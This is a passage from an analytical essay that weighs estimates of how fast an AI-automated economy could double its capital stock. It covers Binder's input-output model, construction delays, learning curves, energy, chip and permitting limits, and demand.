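Multiplying the three gives 12, which they round down. The result is probably still much too high, at least for the first few years. The first two gains overlap, since a well-run firm is productive partly because it has good workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series by Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes a far smaller gain from better management. A factory in the top tenth of its industry gets roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average one, and Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, a gain of little more than 10%. Even under wartime pressure, the American aircraft plants that Ilzetzki studied raised productivity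 by only about 40%.

People also need machines. Binder's figures imply that running every American plant 168 hours a week would, at best, slightly more than double the output of existing machines. A tenfold increase in output would therefore need a lot of new machinery, which takes time to build.

### Two routes to a yearly doubling

The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock to double in about a year once robots can build robots without human help, and they estimate this in two ways.

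The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that value went into new buildings and equipment, replacing the whole stock would take:

**$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion ≈ 2 years**

About half of the value pays for human labour. Automated factories would have to pay for robots instead, but they could run day and night, which Davidson and Hadshar think would more than make up for that cost. They also expect AI management to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

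The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to do work worth its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because manufacturers today spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every year, the cost of new factories would have to be recovered in one year. Rushing construction also costs extra. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is included in the robot's price.

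Davidson and Hadshar trust the second method less, and rightly so, because it values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful. The first method counts only factories, but new machines also need ore and electricity, and power stations are expensive for what they produce. Davidson and Hadshar's answer also varies, from about a year in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

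Production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. Those industries were small and could take workers and materials from the rest of the economy, so their growth is poor evidence of how fast a whole economy could copy itself.

### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder's method covers the whole supply chain. It starts from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses or how much aluminium goes into an aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. The American tables cover about 400 industries, and other government data show what equipment and buildings each industry owns and how quickly they wear out.

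An economy can use its output in three ways if nobody consumes any of it:

**output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital**

Suppose an invented economy makes a single product, which serves as both material and machine. Each $1 of yearly output uses up $0.50 of materials and $0.05 of replacements, and needs $0.75 of capital to produce it. The remaining $0.45 becomes new capital, so the growth rate is:

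**(1 − 0.50 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75 = 0.6 a year**

Growing continuously at that rate, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years. Binder does the same for all industries at once, and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this maximum rate. Binder replaces human labour in each industry with robots, at $30,000 each, and computing time in data centres, and counts the cost of making both.

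This growth is impossible today because a new factory needs new workers, who can't be manufactured. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. With robot workers, it would make sense to reinvest far more.

The table shows how Binder's doubling time, in years, lengthens as each cost is added to the ones above it:

| | Plants run current hours | Round the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the week |
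|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New capital takes time to enter use | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume around half the surplus | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The doubling time depends most on how much people consume, followed by how many hours the plants run. Construction delays and mining costs matter less. The choice of country also seems to make little difference. If labour is free, a coarser calculation for other rich economies mostly gives doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years, with Germany the slowest.

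In Binder's original calculation, making robots and chips ten times more expensive lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years with plants running round the clock. This is a larger effect than Binder's later article suggests. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) says that the same increase would not affect growth significantly. The computing estimate is especially uncertain. It assumes that one server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace over a hundred workers. This assumption is based on an estimate of the brain's computing power that has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if computing were a thousand times more expensive, but expects its cost to fall quickly.

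These figures are all for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. To reach that mix, the American economy would have to raise machinery from 1.1% of output to 17%, and primary metals from 0.6% to almost 7%. Binder therefore estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. The beginning of an industrial explosion would look much like the data-centre boom, with investors outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. The prices of physical goods would therefore rise, and more people might work in factories for a while.

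### Why lead time now slows growth

A fixed lead time doesn't slow the growth of data centres, because their money and equipment come from elsewhere. It would slow the growth of automated factories once they had to supply their own machines, because new factories would have to wait for machines made by earlier ones. A longer construction time would then delay every later generation of factories.

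Let *K* be the amount of capital, *a* the new capital that each unit produces in a year, and *L* the delay before new capital can be used. Then:

**K′(t) = a × K(t − L)**

The left side is the amount of capital entering use at time *t*. The stock that produced it was the stock of *L* years earlier, which was smaller. If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gL), so:

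**g = a × exp(−gL)**

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more costly: the faster the stock is growing, the smaller it was when the machines arriving now were made. Solving the equation gives these doubling times:

| Delay | Capital makes its own value in 1 year (a = 1) | In 6 months (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 0.35 years |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
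| 2 years | 1.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 5 years | 2.6 years | 2.0 years |

Machines that are twice as productive halve the doubling time if there is no construction delay, but cut it by only about a quarter if construction takes five years. In that case, faster construction would help more.

Binder counts as delay only the time when resources are tied up. A factory that takes a year to build uses some of its materials on the first day and some on the last, so the materials are tied up for about six months on average. Binder also leaves out order backlogs. Making a large transformer takes about three months, and the rest of the wait of several years is time in the queue. Leaving out backlogs is right for an economy that already has enough transformer factories. In the first few years there wouldn't be enough, and the queue would delay construction as it did for developers in 2026.

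Slow construction alone doesn't seem to rule out fast growth. In Binder's model, an average delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. The two-year average delay for buildings corresponds to about four years of construction, which is longer than TSMC's first Arizona plant took.

### How much faster could it get?

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Across the American economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of production. Estimates for most industries range from one to ten doublings, and Davidson and Hadshar think one to five is likely for robots. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate should double.

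This compounds very quickly. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each:

**3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years**

In theory, the robots would double infinitely many times within six years. They would run out of energy long before that, and delays in putting new capital to use would also slow their growth. If the delay is six months, the delay equation implies that making capital eight times cheaper shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to 3.5, rather than to the 1.5 months given by Davidson and Hadshar's rule. The doubling time can fall to 1.5 months only if construction and transport speed up too.

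Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast automated factories could eventually double. Some bacteria double in hours, but they have no brains and probably couldn't follow the instructions needed to build a modern economy. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the limit for tiny machines. This is weak evidence, because animals can reproduce without making industrial equipment such as rolling mills. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson agreed that it was wrong to call these speeds an upper bound, because engineers might beat evolution, or might find that anything able to rebuild an economy has to be slower.

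The third part of Binder's series considers only methods that exist or have existed, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. An automated economy would not need offices, canteens or driver's cabs. It could also return to some methods from 1947, when American factories used more workers and less machinery, because robot labour would be cheap. And it would build things to wear out sooner, since it would outgrow a machine built to last 30 years in only three. Some of these savings are guesses. The AI model Claude estimated the minimum cost of building each type of equipment, without measurements to support the estimates.

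The fourth part describes a solar power system that would last one year instead of 25 and could double in ten days to a month. It would depend on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. The estimate covers only energy, and Binder thinks robots and chips could well take longer to double.

### Tasks that resist automation

The main economic objection is that production depends on its weakest links. Suppose a product needs two equally important steps, and a lot of one can only partly make up for a shortage of the other. With a moderate choice for how far it can, the formula that economists use becomes:

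**output = 1 ÷ (1/first step + 1/second step)**

If both steps have a value of 2, output is 1. If machines make the first step unlimited, output rises to 2 and stays there until the second step improves.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so most growth has come from handing more tasks to machines. If American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. In their projections, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

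These results are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks industries had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. Their model is still a good reason to doubt that a surge will follow as soon as robots can do most jobs.

Binder replies that production could still grow a lot if only a few tasks needed people. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. By then, AI would probably have learned to do the last tasks too. But twentyfold growth is just over four doublings, which would take little more than four years at Binder's full speed, and training an electrician takes four or five years. The reply therefore holds if most people can learn the remaining task quickly, perhaps with AI guiding them, but not if the task needs a rare skill.

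The disagreement is mostly about when automation will happen. Binder starts from the point when AI can do all the work, while Jones and Tonetti try to predict how long it will take to get there. Binder makes this point too, calling the usual forecast of slow growth a claim about technology rather than economics. Both views could be right if full automation takes until 2060.

### Minerals, energy and chips

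The need for minerals would slow growth only slightly, because mining accounts for only about 1% of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. Miners dug ore with about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today, and Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would need more than three times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But even a tenfold increase in the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring.

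Davidson and Hadshar add that shortages of raw materials have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes. But finding and producing substitutes takes time. Synthetic rubber took the United States four years even in wartime, and an economy that doubles every year would grow sixteenfold in that time.

Energy is a more serious limit. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning enough coal to replace the oil would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to nuclear power or to solar with batteries would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.5, before allowing for construction delays. The solar estimate is too optimistic because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agreed wasn't nearly enough when a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed it out. Binder finds that,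 with today's solar panels, the power sector would take 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself, while steelmaking and machine tools would take only weeks.

Advanced chips, which came up in the same reader discussion, may be the best physical objection. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also suggests that chip production probably has the longest delay in the cycle of AI improving AI. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build extra chip plants to make up for their long lead times. He admitted he might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry, which seems quite likely. An input-output table puts advanced chips in the same category as the simple ones in a washing machine, and has no separate entry for ASML's lithography machines, whose production was growing slowly despite enormous demand.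 Robots may be able to run on older chips, but nobody has shown that the AI directing them could.

### Permits

Forethought, summarising an interview with Binder, says that automated factories would still double every year under heavy regulation. But Binder's most detailed analysis of delays excludes permit times, so the claim relies on the general finding that longer delays don't slow growth much.

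A long wait for a permit might do little harm by itself, because an owner can apply years before there are any machines to install, and no capital is tied up in the meantime. The number of approvals needed is a bigger problem. After ten years of doubling every year, the economy would be adding about a thousand times as much capacity a year as at the start, and somebody would have to approve the sites for all of it. American towns were already refusing data centres in 2026.

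Binder expects the work to move to whichever state or country allows it, and expects the profits to be so large that one of them always will. American developers did often find another town. But an automated economy would need mines, power, factories and ports, all under one friendly government or several that were willing to trade.

### Who would buy the output?

An economy that doubled every month would outgrow consumer demand. One commenter on Binder's first article asked who would be "buying a car every other day" in such an economy. Slower growth would have plenty of demand to meet. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend on people wanting much more than wealthy Americans have now, or on governments wanting weapons.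 Other commenters suggested that arms races have no natural limit.

Another asked whether people could afford the goods if robots took their jobs. That depends on who owns the robots and how governments tax them, which input-output tables can't show.

The share of output that people reinvest would matter just as much. Davidson acknowledged that the yearly doubling assumes owners reinvest everything, and that reinvesting only 20%, as today, would make growth five times slower. Binder calculates a doubling time of 20 months if half is reinvested, but expects competition to keep the share high. If two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year with full reinvestment, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

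At first, companies would have less reason for caution than turbine makers do. At $30 an hour, a robot working nonstop would do about $260,000 of work a year and repay its $30,000 cost in six weeks. Even if competition cut the value of its work by 90%, it would repay its cost in about 14 months. But each doubling of the robot population would push that value down further, as happens with memory chips when all their makers expand at once. Binder calculates the fastest growth that is physically possible, rather than the growth owners would choose. A comment attached to a repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly argues that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

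### Growing without other industries to draw on

Data centres grew quickly partly by taking workers and memory chips from other industries. An economy trying to multiply everything at once can't do that. The yearly doubling in Binder's model already allows for this, because its industries make all their own inputs. In this respect it is a much better guide than the growth of solar panels or smartphones.

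The first few years are different because the early robot factories would have to take machinery and materials from the existing economy, and there isn't much to take. Machinery makes up only about 1% of American output. Most of the country's capital is in buildings such as houses, shops and offices, which can't be used to make steel. In the model, dismantling some of these buildings for their materials saves a few months at most. Early growth therefore depends on a small group of suppliers, including the makers of machine tools, castings and electrical equipment, which were already struggling to meet demand from data centres in 2026.

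### What carries over from the American build-out

Robots would still face some of the delays seen in America, such as the months of adjustment in a new chip plant and the wait for castings. Power was the slowest input for many data centres, and it is also the slowest part of Binder's model. Faster workers would shorten these delays, but concrete would still need time to harden.

The shortage of electricians would end once robots could do the work, because a factory could make another robot in days. The fastest projects, such as Colossus and Tesla's Shanghai car factory, may therefore be better guides to the speed of automated construction than the American average, although xAI didn't wait for all its permits at Colossus.

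Replacing the workers would not remove the caution that held back makers of turbines, chips and memory. The owner of a foundry with no human staff would still want to know whether orders would last before paying for a second foundry. A single company or government that owned the whole chain, from mines to robots, could avoid this problem by supplying itself. If ownership stayed as divided as it was in 2026, the first doublings would probably take longer than in Binder's model.
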